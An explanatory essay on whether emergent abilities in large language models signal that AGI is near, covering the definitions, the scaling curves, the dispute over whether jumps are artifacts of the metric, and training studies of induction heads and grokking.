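# Do Emergent Abilities Mean That Artificial General Intelligence Is Near?

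## What emergent abilities and AGI are, and the argument that links them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an emergent ability is something that large language models can do and smaller models of the same kind cannot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and depth of human ability, though people define it differently and disagree about whether it already exists. Since 2022, researchers have reported many abilities that seem to appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. Some people argue from these reports that AGI may be close if the jumps are real, and that developers should rethink how they build AI if the jumps are an illusion.

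### Language models, scale and loss

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. In an explainer on emergence, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that programmers specify only how the network learns from data, so they have to find out afterwards what a new model can do.

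Researchers find out what a model can do mostly by prompting it. They write an instruction, or a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. When a model performs a task from such a prompt without further training, researchers call it in-context learning. Developers usually add post-training, in which they train the model on examples of following instructions or with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

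Scale is the size of the training effort, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind most of the later debate, reports that the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The three quantities tend to rise together, but not in fixed proportion, so no single number captures scale. For example, the model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier one, Gopher, but used similar compute.

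Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at one tenth the loss is 2.3, and at certainty it is zero.

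As scale grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that curve. The simplest form is a power law, $L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$, where C is training compute and a and b are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 11% if b = 0.05. Wei and colleagues note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer with a good scaling law can forecast how well the next model will predict text on average. That forecast doesn't show whether the model will be able to add two numbers, and emergence concerns specific abilities of this kind.

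### The 2022 definition and where it came from

The idea is older than language models. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same simple laws, but denied that the rest of science could be worked out from the laws of elementary particles, as some colleagues thought possible in principle. One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens, and the nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride has no measurable rate of flipping, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist who studies sugar needs the concept of handedness,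 which nobody would arrive at by extrapolating from a few particles.

The flipping rate in that series falls without a sudden jump as the molecules get heavier. Other cases in Anderson, such as crystals and superconductors, do involve sharp transitions. The computer scientist Steinhardt (2022) applied the idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, using "emergence" for "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale" and "phase transition" only for changes that are sharp. Uranium reaching critical mass is a sharp change, but emergence also includes gradual ones, such as the specialisation of labour in growing populations.

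Wei and colleagues narrowed both men's general notion to language models. They defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." On a plot of performance against scale, they wrote, scores stay close to random guessing up to a critical threshold and then climb well above chance. Three-digit addition became the standard example. They also called this pattern a phase transition, and Steinhardt's distinction then dropped out of most later discussion.

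### Three properties under one word

The word now covers three properties that can come apart.

The one-sentence definition of an emergent ability requires only that it be absent at small scale, which is a weak condition on its own. CSET makes a comparison to professional basketball players, who have skills they lacked at age five but gained them through many small improvements. Those skills would count as emergent under this definition, but Wei and colleagues made clear elsewhere in their paper that they did not mean abilities that build up gradually.

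How sudden an ability's emergence looks depends on the plot's axes. The usual plots show training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by a fixed factor. A rise that looks vertical may therefore take ten times as much training compute. It is sudden relative to scale, but the plot doesn't show how many months or years it took.

Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecaster as well as the model. In one version of their definition, Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities are absent in small models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from them. That follows if the forecaster extrapolates only from flat, near-random scores, but some other measurement of the small models may already have been changing. In *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) classifies discontinuity as an objective characteristic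 of emergence and unpredictability as a subjective one.

Abruptness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly but predictably, at a known temperature. An ability that grows slowly can still surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it, a gap in forecasting that CSET also mentions.

### The wider sense from complex systems

Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" long before AI researchers did, and in a different sense. McKenzie defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as water is wet and a single water molecule is not. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) similarly quotes a definition that calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced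 rather than explicitly constructed". By that definition, nearly everything a neural network learns is emergent, including grammar and the knowledge that apples grow on trees, because people design only the network's layout and learning procedure. There is little doubt that emergence in this sense is real, but that is not evidence about AGI, because it would be equally true of a very small network.

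Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose a stricter definition in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. It requires a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can predict how water will flow from properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. An ability does not have to appear abruptly to qualify. For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal mechanism that explains an ability without reference to billions of separate parameters. A benchmark curve of any shape cannot reveal such a mechanism. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and report that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested against it.

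The argument about AGI uses neither of these senses. It concerns abilities that arrive suddenly, and perhaps without warning, as scale grows.

### Three definitions of AGI

How near AGI is depends heavily on how it is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to a 2026 heise online report on the company's newer statement of principles. That statement, *Our principles* by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition. Under the economic definition, exam scores are little evidence of how near AGI is. The evidence has to come from workplaces and show systems doing most kinds of paid work better than people do, largely unsupervised.

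Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a far more abstract idea, first in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and then at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned the sentence into a formula,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The formula gives simpler environments more weight, so one with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects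 the justification for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

A more practical drawback of the formula is that it does not by itself show how near AGI is. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) confirms that theirs runs from the simplest reactive agents up to a theoretical optimum. The same paper concedes that nobody can apply the measure directly to a real system. The scale also measures degrees of intelligence without defining the level at which AGI begins, so anyone who wants to predict when AGI will arrive must first choose that level.

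*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human cognitive abilities in psychological testing, and gives each a weight of 10%, so that AGI is a score of 100%. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% each in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7% in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 had earned nothing, and 0% in long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. These individual scores matter more than the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learns.

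Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and a system could reach one without the other. A well-educated adult with no professional training does not outperform humans at most paid work, so a system that scored 100% on their measure might not meet OpenAI's definition. A system that did most paid work by keeping its notes in files might meet OpenAI's definition but score zero for memory.

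Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human cognitive profiles or the efficient learning of new skills, and the result under economic definitions was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement over what counts as AGI but cannot settle it.

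### The argument, written out

The hopeful or alarming half of the argument is that if language models really gain abilities in sudden jumps, then AGI is near. Inferring when AGI will arrive from the shape of performance curves requires three further premises.

1. The jumps continue. Developers go on building larger models, and larger models go on gaining abilities that present ones lack.
2. The jumps add up to generality. The new abilities include the ones that AGI requires and present models are missing.
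3. The jumps come soon. The remaining thresholds lie at scales that developers will reach within years.

Wei and colleagues called tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", but they left open whether more scaling would bring further abilities.

The argument also requires that emergent abilities add up to general intelligence. In the cognitive profile, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so another leap there would leave its AGI score at 57%, whereas the first sign of long-term memory would raise it. Krakauer and colleagues similarly note that calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for generations, yet nobody calls them intelligent. They distinguish emergent capabilities, of which a system may have any number, from emergent intelligence, which is the use of a few general concepts, often by analogy, to solve a broad range of problems.

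The premise about timing needs separate support, because a threshold on a plot shows how much compute an ability requires, but not when developers will reach that amount. If the jumps are also unpredictable, past curves will not show where the next threshold lies. Steinhardt concluded from emergence that observers should expect trends to break more often, and Altman expects emergent behaviours to become harder to predict as the technology advances, but neither forecast includes a date.

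The other half of the argument is that if emergent abilities are illusory, developers should rethink how they build AI. This too depends on premises that usually go unstated. "Illusory" has to mean more than "gradual", since an ability acquired gradually is still an ability. The fault must also lie in the method of training ever larger networks to predict text, not in the tests, and some other method must be more promising.

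### Two meanings of "illusory"

A jump in ability is an illusion if the ability improved gradually and only looked sudden because of how researchers scored it. Three-digit addition is also the standard example here. The usual scoring is all-or-nothing, so an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as gibberish. According to CSET, Stanford researchers rescored such sums in 2023 by counting how many digits a model would have to change to reach the right answer, a continuous metric that registers partial progress. By this measure, the models improved steadily with scale, without a sudden jump.

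An apparent ability is illusory if the model succeeds through something narrower than the skill observers credit it with. Suppose a model could not add but answered three-digit addition problems by looking up stored sums. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, which a network with billions of parameters could plausibly store, and a perfect test score would not by itself rule this out. Berti and colleagues raise the general worry that an impressive capability may be sophisticated interpolation between pieces of training data.

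The two meanings are independent. A model might acquire a stored table of sums or a real method of addition, and either could come in one leap or gradually. People easily confuse the two meanings in public debate. CSET reports that after the Stanford paper, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives described the work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis." The Stanford researchers had argued that the leap came from the choice of metric, but they had not denied that the large models could add.

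## Benchmark scores: sudden jumps and the scoring rules that can create them

The evidence for sudden jumps comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected published results for five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. On eight tasks, the smaller models scored about as well as guessing, while the largest scored much higher.

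### The curves of 2022

Four of the eight tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. One of them tested three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in the version with 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Scores on the other three tasks, which were unscrambling words, transliterating phonetic symbols and answering questions in Persian, jumped at around the same scale.

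The other tasks needed more compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law, history and mathematics, models did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² FLOP or less, but did clearly better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher scored at chance on the trick questions in TruthfulQA until it reached 280 billion parameters. Only the largest GPT-3 model could match a concept such as a compass direction to a grid drawn in text, and only the largest PaLM model scored above chance on a test of word meanings in context.

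For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues give scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls the last step a "significant jump". But the GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and training compute rises 14-fold across that gap. The gaps on MMLU are wider, with compute rising 43-fold from the second-largest model to the largest for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla. A line between two points this far apart looks steep whether the ability grew gradually or suddenly between them.

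In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei accepted that a curve might turn out to be smooth if it included enough model sizes. But he argued that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. He also redrew the arithmetic plot with a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

The eight plots were a selection. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench and 51 from MMLU, plus a few from other papers and a dozen prompting and training techniques that help only large models. Twenty-five of the BIG-Bench tasks emerged only in the largest PaLM model. Two of the 2022 paper's co-authors labelled the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, going through 210 of them and judging which curves showed near-random performance followed by a rise. They found no clear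 pattern in the kinds of task that emerged, and a smaller share of arithmetic tasks were emergent than they expected.

### How a falling loss becomes a jumping score

Steady improvement can produce curves of this shape, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed in 2023. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer, here written ℓ, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

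$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where c and α are constants. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right token, so

$$p = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now let the right answer be L tokens long, and let the scoring rule be all-or-nothing exact match. If an error on one token has no bearing on the others, the expected score is

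$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

Token edit distance counts the corrections an answer needs, and its expected value is roughly L(1 − p). The two metrics compare as follows for a five-token answer.

| Chance p of each right token | Loss per token | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

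When a model's chance of getting each token right (p) rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average number of wrong tokens in a five-token answer falls from 4.5 to 2.5, but the exact-match score rises only from almost zero to 3%. Most of the improvement in exact match comes at higher values of p.

If the power law holds exactly, longer answers shift the whole curve to the right on the usual logarithmic axis without changing its shape or making it steeper. This is because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect on the score as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. The score therefore stays near zero over a longer range of model sizes, even though the model is improving.

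The three scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check. Minus the logarithm of the exact-match score is about Lℓ, so it should also follow the power law. It is 4.6 for a score of 1%, 2.5 for 8% and 0.22 for 80%. It fell by a factor of 1.8 between the smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the 13-billion one. A power law through those two points predicts a score of 79% at 175 billion parameters, close to the actual 80%. The agreement is partly luck, because the 1% is rounded, and a true score of 0.5% or 1.5% would have changed the prediction to 87% or 71%. Still, the best-known jump in this literature is about as big as a smooth power law would make it. But the power law is steep, with each doubling of model size nearly halving the loss on sums. The loss on general text falls far more slowly, and the derivation doesn't explain why sums should improve so fast.

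The flat stretch can also come from a test that is too short, which may not distinguish a weak model from one with no ability. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with p = 0.3 gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on such a test. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right.

Multiple-choice answers are usually too short for p^L to matter, and jumps in their scores come from a threshold instead. The usual rule, which BIG-Bench calls Multiple Choice Grade, gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. If there are two options and the right one's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous metric, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20, because with two options it is the squared gap between 1 and the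 probability of the right answer. A real test averages over many questions, so its score will jump only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false. In a sum, for example, a missed carry can make neighbouring digits wrong too. When errors cluster like this, exact-match accuracy is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, it equals p.

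### Three tests of the explanation

The first test used four OpenAI models that outsiders could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two worked examples in each prompt, and scored the same outputs in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, performance jumped suddenly with model size under exact match but improved steadily under token edit distance. When they tested the models on many more questions, every model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

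Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 needs only one change but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plots from the enlarged test use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like one more even step. The objection to the metric is fair, though exact match has the opposite fault of scoring 2724 the same as gibberish. The objection to the axis is weaker, because the claim was that a smooth fall in loss accounts for the rise, not that the rise is small. A more serious weakness is that there are only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Four points are too few to show that the change across that gap was smooth.

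For the second test, the Stanford researchers checked which metrics the jumps appeared under across all of BIG-Bench. If the jumps are a property of the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. An automatic index, which divides a curve's total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models, flagged possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics. Wei's hand-labelled cases appeared under 4 of the 39, and over 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match.

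That percentage is striking, but it would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. Berti and colleagues add that the automatic index's cutoff of 100 was too strict. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size look like a jump to most people but have an index of only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues, on the other hand, warned that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families produce tens of thousands of curves, and a few will jump through noise alone.

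They then took LaMDA's published answers on multiple-choice tasks that had shown a jump and rescored them using the Brier score instead of Multiple Choice Grade. The jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this covered only three tasks, and one of them showed no visible jump even under the original metric.

The Brier score can also mislead, because a model can improve it without learning anything about the subject. On questions with four options, a model that knows none of the answers averages 1.5 if it puts all its probability on one option at random, but 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes Brier scores that at first improved only to the level of an even spread, then passed it once the training loss had fallen far enough. Wei and colleagues had found a similar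 pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell for right and wrong options alike, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, and the two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. On multiple-choice tasks, then, a smoothly improving score may show only that a model's probabilities are becoming less extreme, and the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of what it knows.

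In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. By giving a point only when a network read a whole batch correctly, they got the same effect with handwritten digits, and again with handwritten characters from many alphabets. These results show that a metric alone can create a jump, but not whether one created any particular jump in a language model.

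### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Researchers had suggested before 2023 that scoring might explain emergence. BIG-Bench's creators had noticed that some jumps disappeared when answers could earn partial credit, and Wei and colleagues had warned that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Wei and colleagues had also plotted LaMDA's loss on six of the emergent tasks and found that in all six it was already improving at scales where the scores were still flat. But they disputed that this settled the matter.

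One of their reasons was that partial credit did not always remove the jumps. They rescored three tasks on which models write out an answer, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words or phrases of an answer with a reference answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing in simulations that both metrics are themselves sharp, so that a small change in the error rate per token changes the score a lot. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because one of its components counts matching runs of four words and a three-word answer has none.

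The loss curves are better evidence, because loss involves no threshold. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent downwards at the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. Wei later pointed to phonetic transliteration, where he saw a large kink in the earlier trend. The Stanford derivation cannot account for this case because it assumes a single power law without kinks, and the Stanford researchers did not claim that it could. They mentioned a rival theory, in which the power law itself breaks at certain scales, and allowed that both explanations might be true of different abilities.

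Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. If the chance p only rises with model size, no scoring rule can make the score fall, so scoring rules alone cannot explain these curves.

Pooling models from many developers partly makes up for the shortage of model sizes. Berti and colleagues describe a statistical study of 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. The curves were continuous and often wavy, and on three of the harder benchmarks scores declined among the largest models. This is evidence against a universal threshold, such as a number of parameters at which every model learns arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family, because the average across families that jump at different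 sizes would still rise gradually.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. For example, it does not explain the sharp changes that researchers have seen in continuous metrics during single training runs. It also does not explain the split between successful and failed runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which still appears when error is measured on a continuous scale.

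### Whether whole answers are what matters

Even if every jump vanished under partial credit, Wei would still prefer exact match for many tasks, because it measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for months and then climbs quickly. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear when researchers change the metric, but he denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage, because real tasks have many such thresholds. For example, a long chain of reasoning works only if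 nearly every step is right.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put numbers on this. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task that it completes with probability s has about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For an even chance of success, an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score 99.9% against 99%, and few people would notice the difference.

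Results on real tasks fall both above and below what this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models handled the first step almost perfectly. But when the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning first, even its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

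Other long tasks turn out easier than the formula predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 office-software jobs for the company Postman. The models completed 74% of the 20-job chains, excluding some that no model passed, whereas multiplying the success rates of the separate jobs gives 41%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which checks only the final job and the earlier jobs it depends on. Either way, p^L predicts the shape of a curve better than its exact height, which it estimates poorly.

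Wei and Barak also question whether smooth curves found after a jump could have helped predict it. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that continuous metrics from small models could predict when a large model's exact-match score would rise sharply, though *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes later successes on several standard benchmarks. Barak raises a problem that is harder to solve. Before a model has solved a complex task, people often don't know which simpler skills the task breaks down into, so they don't know which smooth curves to watch.

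Schaeffer and colleagues claimed less than their title suggests. They did not claim that language models "cannot display emergent abilities", only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private at the time. They also left open whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds, in which case a sharp metric might sometimes be the right one.

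### What rescoring can and cannot show about AGI

Rescoring doesn't change a model's answers, but it shows that a sudden rise in an exact-match score is weak evidence of a new kind of competence, because gradual improvement in per-token accuracy would produce the same rise. Anyone who expects AGI soon because scores jump needs another reason to think that the models' abilities also improved suddenly.

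A smooth curve is equally weak evidence that AGI is far away. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares a model's error rate per step with the length of task it can complete, and derives one from the other. The error rate can't fall below zero, so progress on it appears to level off. Task length is roughly proportional to the inverse of the error rate, so the same progress appears to accelerate without limit. For example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% lowers it by only one percentage point but roughly doubles the task length.

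No choice of metric can show how general a model's abilities are. A model that calculates a sum gets the same score as one that recalls the same answer from memory, whether the metric is exact match or edit distance. Rescoring all 137 abilities on Wei's list with a different metric cannot show whether a model that unscrambles words is any closer to learning from experience.

Defining AGI also involves a choice of metric. OpenAI's economic definition depends on complete jobs, since an employer usually needs the whole job done. A system could therefore improve steadily at every component of office work, fail most complete jobs for years, and then succeed at many of them within a short time. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues gives partial credit, so the same system's score would rise gradually toward 100%.

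## Training experiments: whether abilities are learned suddenly

The 2022 plots left wide gaps between model sizes. Researchers can avoid such gaps by following a single model through training. They save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, along the way and test each one. They can also train the same model many times, or alter its internal parts to see whether an ability appears earlier, later or never. Researchers usually plot the results of these experiments against the amount of training, whereas the 2022 plots compared models of different scale.

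### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change of this kind involves in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked it to a small mechanism inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

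1. At every position, a previous-token head records which token came just before. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds the match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to that word as the next token.

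The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random strings that never occurred in training, so it does not rely on memorized phrases. It can also make some predictions worse. When induction heads formed, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, but worse at completing "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

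Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Loss is a continuous metric, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have created this jump.

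Olsson and colleagues tested whether the formation of induction heads caused the jump in in-context learning. Ordinary one-layer models never made the jump, which fits the mechanism, since they have no earlier layer to hold the previous-token head. When the researchers modified the attention heads so that one layer could carry out the whole mechanism, one-layer models made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models made up only of attention layers destroyed almost all their in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the researchers removed no heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledged that other mechanisms might have formed at the same time.

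Later experiments on small transformers support the link. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy on the test task rose to 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple rule for when this abrupt change happens in a simplified transformer. The wait before the heads form grows with the square of the length of text that the model sees at once, so doubling that length makes the wait about four times as long.

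In-context learning doesn't fit the 2022 definition of emergence well, though. After the jump, a two-layer model showed about as much of it as a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted text better overall, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the first report to Power and colleagues in 2022, who trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic. On a clock with 11 hours, for example, 9 + 5 = 3. The network soon answered all its training sums correctly, but its score on sums held back for testing stayed low for a long time and then climbed steeply.

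Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such networks apart and worked out how they add. The networks represent each number as an angle and combine the angles with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A sum that passes the top of the clock needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the start. Because the researchers knew what the finished method looked like, they could measure how much of it each earlier checkpoint contained. They found three phases. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the rotation method while the test score hardly changed, and finally shed the memorised answers. The score jumped only after the ability had been developing gradually.

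Grokking also shows that both meanings of "illusory" can apply to the same network at different times. Early on, the network gets a perfect score on the training sums by using memorized answers, so its apparent ability to add would be illusory. Later it really can add, and the only illusion is that it gained this ability suddenly.

Such internal measures have so far worked mostly in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they could not have used the measures as a warning the first time. Grokking is also an imperfect model of how language models learn, because it begins after a network has fitted its training data completely, and language models rarely fit a large collection of text completely. A language model may still fit some patterns, such as addition, long before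 the rest.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted scores against the loss on the training text instead of model size or training compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

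On each task, the points from all the models fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model that had trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss. A fixed size threshold is hard to find because, with other data and longer training, a small model can reach a loss that once required a large one. LLaMA-13B, for instance, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions despite using less training compute.

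Eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, meaning that they typically gave the right token a probability of 11%. After that, the researchers write, scores climbed "gradually". The ability therefore has a definite starting point but develops by degrees.

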